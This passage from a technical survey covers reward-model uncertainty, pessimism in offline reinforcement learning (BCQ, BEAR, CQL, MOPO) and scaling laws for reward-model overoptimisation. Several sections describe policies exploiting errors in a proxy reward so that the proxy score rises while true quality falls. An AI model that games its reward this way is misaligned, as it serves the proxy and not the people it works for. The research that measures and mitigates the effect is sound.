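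Some newer methods replace the human rater or the fitted reward model. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model judges the responses, either by supplying comparisons for training a reward model or by scoring responses directly. Running the judge several times shows how much its verdicts vary, but it can repeat the same mistake each time. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a program checks the response, for example by comparing a final answer with the known solution or by running tests on code. Nobody has to fit this reward to human judgements, so there is no posterior over fitted functions to discard, although faulty code may still pass incomplete tests. Such checks are not available for qualities like tact. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model or the second stage, but its usual form still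 returns a single fit.

Research on using several evaluators has continued alongside these methods. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) cites work that uses ensembles to penalise uncertain rewards and select comparisons for labelling. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a procedure that averages several judges' calibrated scores to label response pairs for DPO, and picks out prompts on which the judges disagree.

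### What a single fit discards

A reward model with a linear last layer is simple enough to show exactly what is missing. Let z be the list of features that the earlier layers compute for a response, and let the score be w·z. Fitting returns the best weights ŵ. The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centred on ŵ. Its precision, the inverse of its covariance, is the matrix H of second derivatives of the loss at ŵ, with the loss summed over the comparisons. A sharply curved loss means that small changes in a weight would fit the data much worse, so the data determines that weight well. The score of a response then has standard deviation

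√(zᵀ H⁻¹ z).

For the Bradley-Terry loss without a prior,

H = Σ p(1 − p) d dᵀ,

where d is the difference between the features of the two responses in a comparison and p is the predicted probability that the first one wins. A comparison therefore adds precision only in directions in which its two responses differ. If no comparison varies some feature, the data gives the weight on that feature no precision at all, as with lava in Alice's training environment. A comparison with a nearly certain outcome also adds little, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero.

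Suppose there are two features, and H is diagonal with entries 100 and 2. Each comparison between responses that differ by one unit in a feature adds p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4, to that feature's entry. The entry of 100 therefore takes at least 400 such comparisons, while eight can be enough for the entry of 2. The fitted weights are (1, 0.3), and the true weights are (1, −0.2). An optimiser has found two candidates.

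| Candidate | Features | Fitted score | Standard deviation | Score minus one standard deviation | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Second | (0.5, 10) | 3.5 | 7.1 | −3.6 | −1.5 |

The second candidate scores higher under the point estimate, though it is truly much worse. Subtracting one standard deviation puts the first candidate ahead. The second weight is off by 0.5, an ordinary error given its standard deviation of 0.71. But the second candidate has a value of 10 on that feature, so the error adds 5 to its score. Each unit an optimiser adds to the second feature raises the fitted score by 0.3 and lowers true quality by 0.2.

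We can also use H to choose which comparison to ask people for next. At the fitted weights, one comparison between responses that differ by 10 units in the second feature would add about 4.5 to that feature's precision, more than tripling it. The same reasoning is behind asking people to compare responses on which reward models disagree.

Using a prior is an alternative to subtracting a standard deviation. If the developer trusts this approximate posterior and cares only about average quality, the second candidate is the right choice, with a 64% chance of being better. But the calculation used no prior, so it left the fitted weight at 0.3. Suppose the developer knows from experience that weights on features of this kind average 0, with a standard deviation of 0.2. That prior has a precision of 25, against 2 from the data, so the weight shrinks to 0.3 × 2/27, or about 0.02. The second candidate's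 score then falls to 0.7, below the first candidate's 1.0. The developer also needs H for this correction, to tell which of the two weights to shrink.

The cautious rule also depends on where the features are measured from, a weakness that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in worst-case planning. If the second candidate is the zero point, its score is 0 with no uncertainty. The first candidate becomes (0.5, −10), with a score of −2.5 and a standard deviation of 7.1, so its lower bound is −9.6. The same rule now picks the second candidate, although no comparison has changed. Developers therefore have to choose a sensible reference, such as a typical response from the training data. In a preliminary test in Lavaland, measuring from the average features in the training environment worked best.

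Storing H for the last layer can take little memory. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, so a full matrix for a linear head has about 17 million entries, less than 1% of the model's parameter count. Developers avoided ensembles of large models because of the resources needed, but the resources needed are a weaker reason for recording no uncertainty at all.

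### Confidence far from the data

The example assumed that the score keeps rising in a straight line far beyond the data, and many neural networks do behave this way. A common building block, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A network of ReLUs and linear layers is a linear function plus a constant as long as no unit switches on or off. There are finitely many on-off patterns, and Hein and colleagues proved that scaling up an input eventually leads into a region where the pattern stops changing. Beyond that point, the gaps between the network's outputs almost always grow in proportion to the distance, which produces the near-certain predictions described earlier.

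A small case shows how this happens. Suppose a reward depends on the number x of references in an answer through

r(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 1.5·max(0, x − 1).

The first reference adds 2 points and each further one adds 0.5. If the training answers have at most two references, the data supports the formula only up to r(2) = 2.5. But the formula gives r(20) = 11.5, which predicts that a rater will prefer twenty references to two with a probability of 99.99%. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way of making a classifier less confident, only shifts the overconfidence to higher reference counts, because the gap in scores still grows with each added reference.

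Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, whose units respond only to inputs near the training examples. Far from the data, these networks assign almost equal probabilities to all classes, so the high confidence of ReLU networks comes from their architecture, not the data. Language reward models fall between these two types. They are not built purely from ReLU units, and most rescale their features to a limited size before the last layer, so their scores are bounded. The scores can still be badly wrong in directions along which few of the training comparisons varied.

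Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, asked how much it helps to keep a posterior over the last layer's weights alone. For a choice between two options, let m be the fitted gap in score and v the variance of that gap. Averaging the predicted probability over the posterior gives approximately

σ(m / √(1 + πv/8)).

In the two-candidate example, m is 2.5 and v is 50. The point estimate gives the second candidate a 92% chance of winning a comparison, and the averaged prediction gives it 63%. Far from the data, m and √v both grow in proportion to the distance, so their ratio levels off. If two responses differ only in the second feature, the point estimate approaches 100% as the difference grows, but the averaged probability never exceeds 66%.

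The method works on a trained network without retraining it, but it requires a prior. A wider prior lowers confidence both far from the data and on familiar inputs, where high confidence may be justified.

The theorem guarantees only that the limit is below 100%, so it can still be close to 100%. If two responses differ only in the first feature, which has a precision of 100, the limit is above 99.9999%. The posterior contains only linear functions of the features, so a well-measured slope looks reliable at any distance. It cannot represent, for example, extra detail that improves answers up to a point and then makes them tedious. The features are also fixed. If the earlier layers give a strange response the same features as an ordinary good one, much as the Lavaland classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target, the last layer will assign it the same small uncertainty.

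Kristiadi and colleagues proved that the averaged probability is exactly 50% whenever the original one is, so better calibration also never changes which of two responses is predicted to win. This is an advantage for a classifier, because its accuracy does not suffer, but it means the second of the two candidates above still wins, at 63% instead of 92%. An optimiser will keep choosing it unless developers also shrink poorly measured weights or subtract a penalty for uncertainty.

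## Overestimation in offline reinforcement learning and the turn to pessimism, 2018 to 2021

While language-model developers were settling on a single reward model, researchers in offline reinforcement learning began to penalise uncertainty. Their methods learn a policy from a fixed record of past actions, with no chance to try new ones. This appeals to people working on medicine or driving, where trial and error is dangerous and old records are plentiful.

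### How a guess becomes a training target

Most of the methods build on Q-learning, which Thrun and Schwartz had analysed in 1993. Its estimates form the Q-function, where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s. Each entry in the record contains a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′, and training moves Q(s, a) towards the target

r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′).

The record supplies r and s′, but the maximum runs over every next action a′, including actions that nobody took in s′. The network's values for those actions are extrapolations. If even one of these values is too high, the maximum may select that action, which carries the error into the target for the previous step.

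Suppose a dataset records a robot walking down a corridor, with a reward of 1 for the final step and 0 for every earlier step. At the last position the robot only ever went forward, which is worth 1, but the network assigns a value of 5 to turning left. With γ = 0.99, the estimate one step earlier becomes 4.95. Ten steps before the last position it is 4.5, although the true value there is 0.9. The network can match every target exactly, so the error need not show up in the training loss.

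Extrapolation errors can also compound, because raising the value of a recorded action usually raises the network's output for similar actions. Suppose a recorded action gives no reward and leads back to the same state, so its true value is 0, and the network's estimate for some untried action is always 5% higher than its estimate for the recorded one. With a discount factor of 0.99, each round of updates multiplies the recorded action's estimate by 0.99 × 1.05, or about 1.04, so an initial value of 1 grows to 48 after 100 rounds. Without the untried action, it would shrink to 0.37.

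In *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation*, Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2021) describe this loop and explain why it does less harm when an agent can act. An agent that overrates an action will try it, observe the result and lower the estimate. In the offline setting, the agent never gets that observation. Double Q-learning does not make up for this, because two networks fitted to the same data can both overrate an action missing from it.

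### Agents that did worse than the source of their data

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, called the problem extrapolation error. They demonstrated it on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using DDPG, a standard algorithm that trains one network to estimate Q-values and another to output the action with the highest value. In each experiment, one agent acted and produced a record, and a second agent, starting from random parameters, learned only from that record. They ran each experiment with five random seeds.

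They tried three kinds of record:

- The first agent trained for a million steps with a lot of random noise added to its actions, so that the record was varied. The second agent then learned from the finished record.
- Both agents trained side by side for a million steps on the same growing record. Only the first agent chose actions.
- A fully trained expert produced a million steps, and the second agent learned from those.

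The second agent did much worse than the first in all three experiments. When the two trained side by side, the gap appeared in every trial, even though they used the same algorithm and the same data. When the second agent trained on the expert's data, it soon began choosing actions that the expert never took. Its value estimates diverged and it failed to learn the task.

An example in the paper's appendix shows how learning from a record of perfect behaviour can still produce a bad policy. There are two states and two actions, and the only reward is 1 for choosing action 1 in state 0. The record contains the best behaviour, which is action 1 in state 0 and action 0 in state 1. An older method estimates the value of an action from recorded uses of the same action in nearby states. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, it values the two recorded choices at 5.3 and 4.7. It has only one example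 of action 1, so it assigns 5.3 to that action in state 1 as well. The resulting policy chooses action 1 in both states, even though that action earns nothing in state 1.

Fujimoto and colleagues list three sources of extrapolation error. First, the dataset may contain nothing similar to the action being evaluated. Second, it may contain too few examples to estimate how often each outcome follows. Third, training weights each action by how often it occurs in the dataset, so the fit may be poor on actions that the new policy takes often but the old one rarely took. The third also applies to reward models, because their loss gives most weight to the most common kinds of comparison.

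Coverage, meaning how well the data represents what a given policy would do, seems to matter more than the quality of the recorded behaviour. DDPG learned two small tasks, a pendulum and a two-jointed arm, from only 5,000 steps of random actions, which covered most of what could happen.

More data of the same kind may not help. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, trained a similar algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), on expert records of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The resulting policy earned negative rewards while its estimated values were very large, and adding samples did not fix this. They traced the growth of the error with the inequality

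error after update k ≤ new fitting error + γ · (largest expected error at the next state after update k − 1).

If every update adds a fitting error of at most δ, the total error can reach δ/(1 − γ), which is 100δ when γ = 0.99. Nothing keeps δ small for actions that are missing from the recorded data.

*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports the same pattern in Atari games, where standard algorithms trained on the recorded play of a single policy did worse than that policy.

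### Staying near the recorded actions

Fujimoto and colleagues addressed this with batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), which restricts the maximum to actions like those in the record. A generative model learns which actions the record contains in each kind of state. For each decision it proposes ten actions, another network adjusts each of them slightly, and the agent takes the one with the highest Q-value. BCQ would imitate the record if it used one proposal and no adjustment, and would become ordinary Q-learning if proposals and adjustments were unlimited. With larger adjustments on expert data, the value estimates became less stable and performance fell.

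BCQ also trains two Q-networks and builds its targets from 75% of the lower estimate plus 25% of the higher one. Estimates of 4 and 10 combine to 5.5, whereas their average is 7, and the gap below the average grows as the networks disagree more.

In the Hopper experiments, BCQ matched or beat the agent that had collected the data. It also did much better than a faulty demonstrator whose actions were random 30% of the time and noisy the rest. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that a simplified version of BCQ does at least as well as the policy that collected the data, starting from any state in the data, if the task has no randomness and the data consists of complete runs.

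Kumar, Tucker and colleagues objected that keeping the new policy close to the recorded one is too restrictive. If the recorded policy chose almost at random among ten actions, the new policy must also act almost at random, even when the record shows which action is best. Their method, BEAR, tries to exclude only actions that the recorded policy took with probability below a small threshold ε. The new policy may choose the best of the remaining actions every time. A lower ε admits more good actions but also more poorly measured ones. In practice the recorded policy is unknown, so BEAR approximates the rule by comparing samples of recorded actions with samples from the new policy.

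### Lowering the values of unsupported actions

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, left the policy unrestricted and changed the Q-function instead. Write a_rec for the recorded action. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) minimises

α · average of [log Σ_a e^(Q(s, a)) − Q(s, a_rec)] + ½ · average of [Q(s, a_rec) − target]².

The second part is the usual fit to the targets. In the first part, the logarithm of the sum is a smooth version of the maximum, so minimising it lowers the highest values in each state, while the subtracted term raises the value of the recorded action. Suppose three actions have values of 1, 1 and 4, and only the first is in the record. The first part then pushes the third action's value down with a strength of 0.91α, the second's down with 0.05α, and the recorded action's up with 0.95α. It therefore pushes an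 unsupported action's value down hardest when the network rates that action highly, which is when a maximiser would choose it.

If there are only two actions, the first part of the CQL loss is exactly the Bradley-Terry loss with the recorded action as the winner. CQL in effect adds artificial comparisons in which the recorded action always beats the alternatives. These comparisons are often wrong, since a record may contain many bad actions, and the fit to observed rewards has to counteract them.

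Kumar, Zhou and colleagues proved that, with a large enough α, the estimated value of a policy is very likely not to exceed its true value. The guarantee covers the average over the actions the policy takes, so the estimates for individual actions may still be too high. For simplicity, the main derivation assumes that every action has some chance of appearing in the record.

The paper compares methods on D4RL, a standard collection of datasets with scores scaled so that a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100. These are the results for HalfCheetah.

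| Source of the record | SAC, no correction | Imitation | BEAR | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 30.5 | 2.1 | 25.5 | 35.4 |
| Half-trained policy | −4.3 | 36.1 | 38.6 | 44.4 |
| Expert | −1.9 | 107.0 | 108.2 | 104.8 |
| Random policy and expert | 53.0 | 1.3 | 24.6 | 92.5 |

Without a correction, the maximiser learned more from a random policy's data than from an expert's. The random data is a poor example to copy, but it includes the outcomes of many different actions. The expert data contains almost no mistakes, so training doesn't correct any overestimate of a mistake's value. CQL has its biggest advantage on the mixed data, which contains both good actions to find and bad ones to reject.

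CQL outperformed earlier methods in some tests but not all. Trained on 1% of an agent's recorded play, it scored 14,012 in the Atari game Q*bert, while the better of two earlier methods scored 384. Trained on 10%, it scored lower than one of those methods in Seaquest and lower than the other in Asterix.

### Penalising an uncertain model of the world

Some methods first learn a model that predicts the next state, and then train the policy inside that simulation. The policy can then visit situations that the record lacks, but it may also exploit places where the simulation is wrong. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replaced the reward with

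r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a),

where u is an estimate of the model's error. They proved that if u is never smaller than the true prediction error, and λ is large enough, the penalised return of any policy is at most its real return. A policy that does well under the penalty must then do at least that well in reality.

The proof can require a very large λ. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, a general bound gives λ = 99, so an error of 0.05 subtracts almost 5 from the reward for a step, when no step can earn more than 1. Practitioners therefore tune λ, and the guarantee no longer strictly applies. The proof also gives no method for finding a valid u. MOPO trains an ensemble of models, each of which predicts an average next state and a spread around it. According to *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024), the original paper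 tried only the largest predicted spread as its penalty. That spread mainly measures aleatoric uncertainty, although the danger comes from epistemic uncertainty. Later researchers tested measures of disagreement between the models.

*MOReL* (2020), which appeared at about the same time, does use disagreement between models. According to *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), it measures the largest distance between any two models' predicted next states. If this exceeds a threshold, the simulated episode moves to a halt state with a large negative reward. MOReL can use situations that are absent from the record as long as the models' predictions are close. Yu and colleagues argue that a graded penalty has an advantage over a threshold because it lets a policy take a few risky steps to reach a familiar and rewarding area.

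Disagreement between models is useful only if they disagree where they are wrong. Fujimoto and colleagues tested this by training ensembles of four and ten Q-networks on a million steps of expert behaviour. They also trained a policy solely to choose actions on which the networks agreed. If agreement reliably indicated familiar actions, the policy would have copied the expert, but it failed to do so with either ensemble. The ensembles still stabilised the value estimates, and the larger one measured uncertainty more accurately.

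### Why a lower bound helps

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, separated the effect of choosing from the effect of having too little data. Their result covers tasks with many steps, but a single choice is enough to show the argument. Let μ(a) be the true value of an action and m(a) its estimate. Let a* be the best action and â the one that the learner chooses. The value lost by choosing â is

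μ(a*) − μ(â) = [m(â) − μ(â)] + [μ(a*) − m(a*)] + [m(a*) − m(â)].

Adding up the right-hand side confirms the identity. Jin and colleagues call the three brackets spurious correlation, intrinsic uncertainty and optimisation error. Optimisation error is never positive if the learner picks the highest estimate. As in Smith and Winkler's argument, intrinsic uncertainty averages zero for unbiased estimates, but spurious correlation can be large because the same data determines both the choice of â and the error in its estimate. This is the optimiser's curse, but Jin and colleagues also let the amount of data differ between actions and showed how a learner can use that difference.

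Suppose the best action has a true value of 1, and 50 others each have a true value of 0. The dataset contains 100 trials of the best action and one trial of each of the others, with standard normal noise on each trial. The highest estimate among the 50 averages about 2.2, so a learner that picks the action with the highest estimate chooses one with a true value of 0 more than 99.9% of the time.

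Now let Γ(a) be a margin large enough that |m(a) − μ(a)| ≤ Γ(a) for every action at once, with high probability. The pessimistic learner ranks actions by the lower bound m(a) − Γ(a). Put this bound in place of m in the decomposition. The spurious correlation term becomes m(â) − Γ(â) − μ(â), which cannot be positive, however the learner chose â. The intrinsic uncertainty term becomes μ(a*) − m(a*) + Γ(a*), which is at most 2Γ(a*). So the total loss is at most

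2Γ(a*).

The bound now depends only on how well the data covers the best action, not on the 50 poorly measured ones. The learner does not need to know which action is best. With a margin of three standard errors, Γ is 0.3 for the best action and 3 for the rest, and the pessimistic learner picks a worthless action less than 1% of the time.

Pessimism can also make the learner miss a better action. If one of the 50 had a true value of 3, the pessimistic learner would still choose the familiar action about three times in four, while the learner that trusts raw estimates would choose the better one roughly three times in four. The pessimistic learner's loss is within the theorem's bound, which is 6 here because Γ(a*) is 3. Jin and colleagues proved that, for the linear problems they studied, no method can do much better in the worst case.

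Shrinkage towards a prior does better on average when the prior is right, as Smith and Winkler's argument implies. The guarantee for pessimism needs no prior, which is attractive when nobody can say how good untried actions tend to be. It does need a valid margin. For linear functions of features φ, Jin and colleagues used

Γ = β · √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ),

where Λ adds up φφᵀ over the record, plus a small constant on the diagonal, and β is a multiplier. This has the same form as the standard deviation √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z) of a reward model with a linear last layer. An action can therefore have a small margin without ever appearing in the record, provided its features resemble recorded ones. Nobody has an equally simple valid margin for a large neural network whose features are themselves learned.

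*False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) turned the analysis into a practical algorithm. The algorithm combines a lower bound with a term that favours recorded actions, and the weight on that term shrinks during training.

### The problem in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still treat overestimation of unfamiliar actions as a central difficulty. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) links it to the way ReLU networks extrapolate linearly beyond their training data. In one D4RL dataset for Hopper, recorded actions averaged 62% of the maximum possible size, while the actions that maximised the fitted Q-function averaged 95%. In three other datasets, recorded actions averaged 81% to 84% and the maximising actions 98% or 99%.

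Layer normalisation, which rescales a network's internal features and so bounds its output, barely changed these figures. This matters for language reward models because most of them also rescale their features, and a bounded score can still be highest at the edge of what is possible. The researchers' remedy combines layer normalisation with larger rewards, and trains the network to give very low values to actions far outside the allowed range, so that its output slopes downwards beyond the data.

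*Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and Zhang, 2026) uses the lower of two Q-networks' estimates as a lower bound. This equals the average of the two minus half the gap between them. The method shifts the policy's actions slightly in the direction that raises this bound, and it improved two existing algorithms. But two networks give only a crude measure of epistemic uncertainty. The 2025 paper on infeasible actions cites earlier work in which methods that relied on ensembles alone needed up to 500 networks.

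*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies a MOPO-style penalty for the learned model's epistemic uncertainty to real robots. However, *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that MOPO often fails to match expert performance even when the training data includes it. The policy can exploit model errors if the penalty is too small, and it rejects good behaviour if the penalty is too large or applied in the wrong places.

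### How far reward models fit the pattern

Searching for the response that a reward model scores highest is the single-choice case that Jin and colleagues analysed, with the prompt as the state and the whole response as the action. Their spurious correlation term applies unchanged, and researchers have since proved similar guarantees for preference data.

The biggest difference is that a reward model that scores whole responses is not trained on its own estimates, a practice called bootstrapping, so its errors do not compound. Some training algorithms fit a separate network to predict the reward a half-written response will earn, but that network's predictions do not alter the reward model.

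Gulcehre and colleagues removed the maximum from training by using the next action in the record as a′, which gives the value of the recorded policy. They chose the action with the highest value only when they deployed the agent. This change and an extra ranking term together reduced overestimation by orders of magnitude. Much of the runaway growth in value estimates in offline reinforcement learning therefore probably comes from repeated maximisation, which reward models avoid.

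A single maximisation can still go wrong. Gulcehre and colleagues added the ranking term because the final choice could be an overrated action that was absent from the record. The term pushes such actions below recorded ones from successful episodes. The measurements of action size in the 2025 paper also support this, since those Q-functions too were trained only on recorded actions, and one search reached the extremes. Best-of-n with a reward model also consists of one fit followed by one search.

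Language models have another advantage. An offline robot learner has to predict what an untried action would lead to, but adding a word to a text just produces the longer text. A language model can therefore generate as many new responses as developers can afford, with no error in predicting the result of each added word. But generating responses doesn't provide new judgements of them. A robot that tries an overrated action in the real world gets evidence against it, whereas a language model that tries an overrated response gets the same inflated score from the same reward model. Only fresh labels can correct the score, and Ziegler and colleagues collected these when they retrained their reward model as the policy changed. Working offline is thus partly a choice for developers who can pay for more labels.

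The remedies carry over unevenly. Best-of-n resembles BCQ without the adjustments, since in both a model of acceptable behaviour proposes candidates and a learned function picks one. But BCQ used ten proposals, while developers using best-of-n may draw thousands. The KL penalty resembles a rule to stay close to the recorded policy, so the objection behind BEAR applies to it too. If a policy always gives the best of ten equally likely responses, its KL divergence is log 10, or about 2.3, even though the reward model's training data may cover all ten well.

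The starting policy is also not always a good guide to the reward model's training data. Developers know its exact probabilities, whereas BCQ and BEAR had to estimate those of the policy that produced the recorded data. But the labelled comparisons may come from other models or from earlier versions of the same model. A response can then be common under the starting policy but unlike anything in the comparisons, in which case the KL penalty offers little protection.

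### A closer match: searching for designs

In offline model-based optimisation, researchers fit a function to a fixed set of designs and their measured scores, then search for a new design with the highest predicted score. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, observe that errors in the fitted function can drive the search towards unfamiliar designs that score badly in reality. This is the same failure that developers fear with a reward model, and here it can arise without bootstrapping or a sequence of states.

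Their conservative objective models adapt the idea behind CQL. During training, the method starts from recorded designs and repeatedly changes them in the direction that raises the predicted score, just as an optimiser would. It then trains the function to give the resulting designs lower values relative to recorded ones, while still fitting the measurements. With f for the fitted function, x for a recorded design with measured score y, and x̃ for a design that the search found, the loss is

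α · (average f(x̃) − average f(x)) + ½ · average of (f(x) − y)².

The analogous method for a reward model would sample responses from the policy during training and lower their scores relative to labelled responses. Like CQL, it needs no explicit estimate of uncertainty, because the search finds where the function is dangerously high. But the penalty adds no evidence about those responses, so it lowers the score of a real improvement just as it would lower the score of an error. α alone determines how strong the evidence for a new design has to be.

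Design problems still differ from reward modelling in two ways. Designs come with measured scores, whereas reward models usually learn from comparisons, although *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) also approaches design problems through ranking. A design search also needs only a few good candidates, which engineers can often build and measure before relying on them, but a language model answers new prompts all the time, so people can check only a small share of the responses optimisation selects.

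## Measuring what happens as optimisation proceeds, from 2022

Stiennon and colleagues detected overoptimisation in 2020 by asking people to compare summaries from a few policies. Tracing the whole curve this way would take a huge number of human judgements, because every point needs its own set and neighbouring points differ only slightly. Researchers have since used two checks that need fewer human judgements. They compare a reward model's score either with that of a larger model, which is treated as correct, or with those of other reward models fitted to the same human judgements.

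### A large reward model as the judge

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, took the first approach. Their gold reward model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work, and the experiment treated its score as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and recorded the proxy and gold scores as optimisation proceeded.

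With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The proxies were inaccurate because they had too little data, too few parameters or an imperfect fit. Rater disagreement cannot explain the fall in the gold score, because the gold model's labels contained none.

### The fitted curves

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one, and let R be the gain in gold score. Gao and colleagues found that two simple formulas fit their results:

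best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficients a and b differ by method and proxy. A larger a means faster improvement at the start, and a larger b means an earlier and steeper decline.

Setting the slope to zero gives the peak of each curve. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). The gain falls back to zero at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), and the gain falls back to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

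Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-n. The peak then comes at a KL divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 samples, and losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion. A developer using best-of-n with such a proxy might waste effort but could hardly end up worse off than at the start. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit, because the KL divergence keeps growing as training continues.

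Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, a KL divergence of about 6, and it then accurately predicted the gold score for up to 60,000 samples, a divergence of about 10. The formula for reinforcement learning is less reliable. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it cannot be right near that point, but they kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted and extrapolated worse. The location of its peak is also very sensitive to the coefficients. With a = 0.75 and b = 0.25, the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of 55, but if b is 10% lower, the peak moves to 106.

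Fitting either curve requires gold scores, but a developer normally sees only the proxy score during training. Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score.

Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence than the other method to reach the same improvement, and far more to reach the same decline. A policy can change in ways that increase the divergence but affect neither score, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the amount of optimisation between methods. The two methods looked much more alike when the gold score was plotted against the proxy score instead, although reinforcement learning reached a higher gold score at its peak.

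Gao and colleagues attribute part of the gap between the two scores to selection for noise in the proxy's scores, which lowers a. They attribute the decline, and so most of b, to responses unlike the proxy's training data. This is an interpretation, since the fitted curve alone cannot identify the cause, but it is consistent with the earlier result that independent normal errors of equal size cannot make best-of-n worse as n grows.

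### Model size, data and the KL penalty

Larger proxies were more robust to optimisation. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, the coefficient *a* could be kept the same for every proxy size, and only *b* fell as the proxy grew. Policy size had little effect on overoptimisation. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it performed better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

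More data also raised the gold score and narrowed the gap, though Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance on held-out pairs. Training four times on the same comparisons did not change the gold score, but using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially, because the proxies lacked information that more training on the old data could not supply.

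Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a formula for the effect of data. Suppose that the true quality of responses is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and that p is the fraction of all responses that would be relevant to a given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

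The first limit comes from the policy, which cannot gain more than σ√(2K) by moving a distance K. The second comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, about 2pM of them relevant to the prompt, and the best of N normal draws exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 log N). Letting K grow faster than log M therefore brings no further gain and risks overoptimisation.

This model assumes that a comparison gives information only about the responses in it, whereas real reward models generalise. The prediction nonetheless did well in an experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxies, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score under best-of-n, compared with 99.0% for a line in log M and 57% for a line in M. The results for those proxies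 are too close to distinguish √(log M) from log M, although √(log M) fitted better for the larger proxies. Either way, returns diminish quickly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. The study trained no policies by reinforcement learning and used no human labels.

Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in most runs. When they turned it on, the policy reached a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence but no higher gold score. The penalty only made the policy stop moving away from its starting point sooner, so its effect on quality resembled that of ending training early. One would expect this from a penalty that doesn't account for how well the data supports each score. The researchers warned that the result might depend on their training settings.

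Collecting fresh labels as the policy changes should help more. If a and b stay the same in every round, and the distance d is split evenly over k rounds with a new proxy in each, the reinforcement learning formula predicts an extra gain of

b · d · log k.

Going from one round to two adds 0.69·b·d, and from two to three only 0.41·b·d. Later experiments fit this pattern. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining reward models on updated human feedback slows overoptimisation, but each further round helps less. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), researchers updated a proxy that learned only an expert model's numerical scores. Each update corrected the proxy, but the policy overoptimised the new version within 200 training steps.

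### Limits of a synthetic judge

A gold model can answer any number of questions at little cost, but it is not a person. The experiment measures the gap between a proxy and the source of its labels. It leaves out a second gap, between the labels and what people actually want, as when a rater prefers an answer that only looks correct. Gao and colleagues call this omission the main limitation of their work. They also note that reward models may be correlated with one another. The gold model and the proxies shared the GPT-3 architecture, so they may have had faults in common, and such faults would not have shown up as a difference between the two scores.

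Optimising a proxy can produce patterns other than a rise in quality followed by a fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis of methods that select among samples, which found that quality can improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. The outcome depends on how the proxy's errors relate to the responses that optimisation favours.

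The rise and fall does appear with other kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a policy on medical questions with a reward based on a written list of criteria, and tested it on a different medical benchmark. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240. By step 600 it had fallen, while the proxy score had climbed to 72%.

### Methods without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and similar methods might seem to avoid the problem. In place of a fitted score, DPO uses

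β · log(π(y) / π₀(y)),

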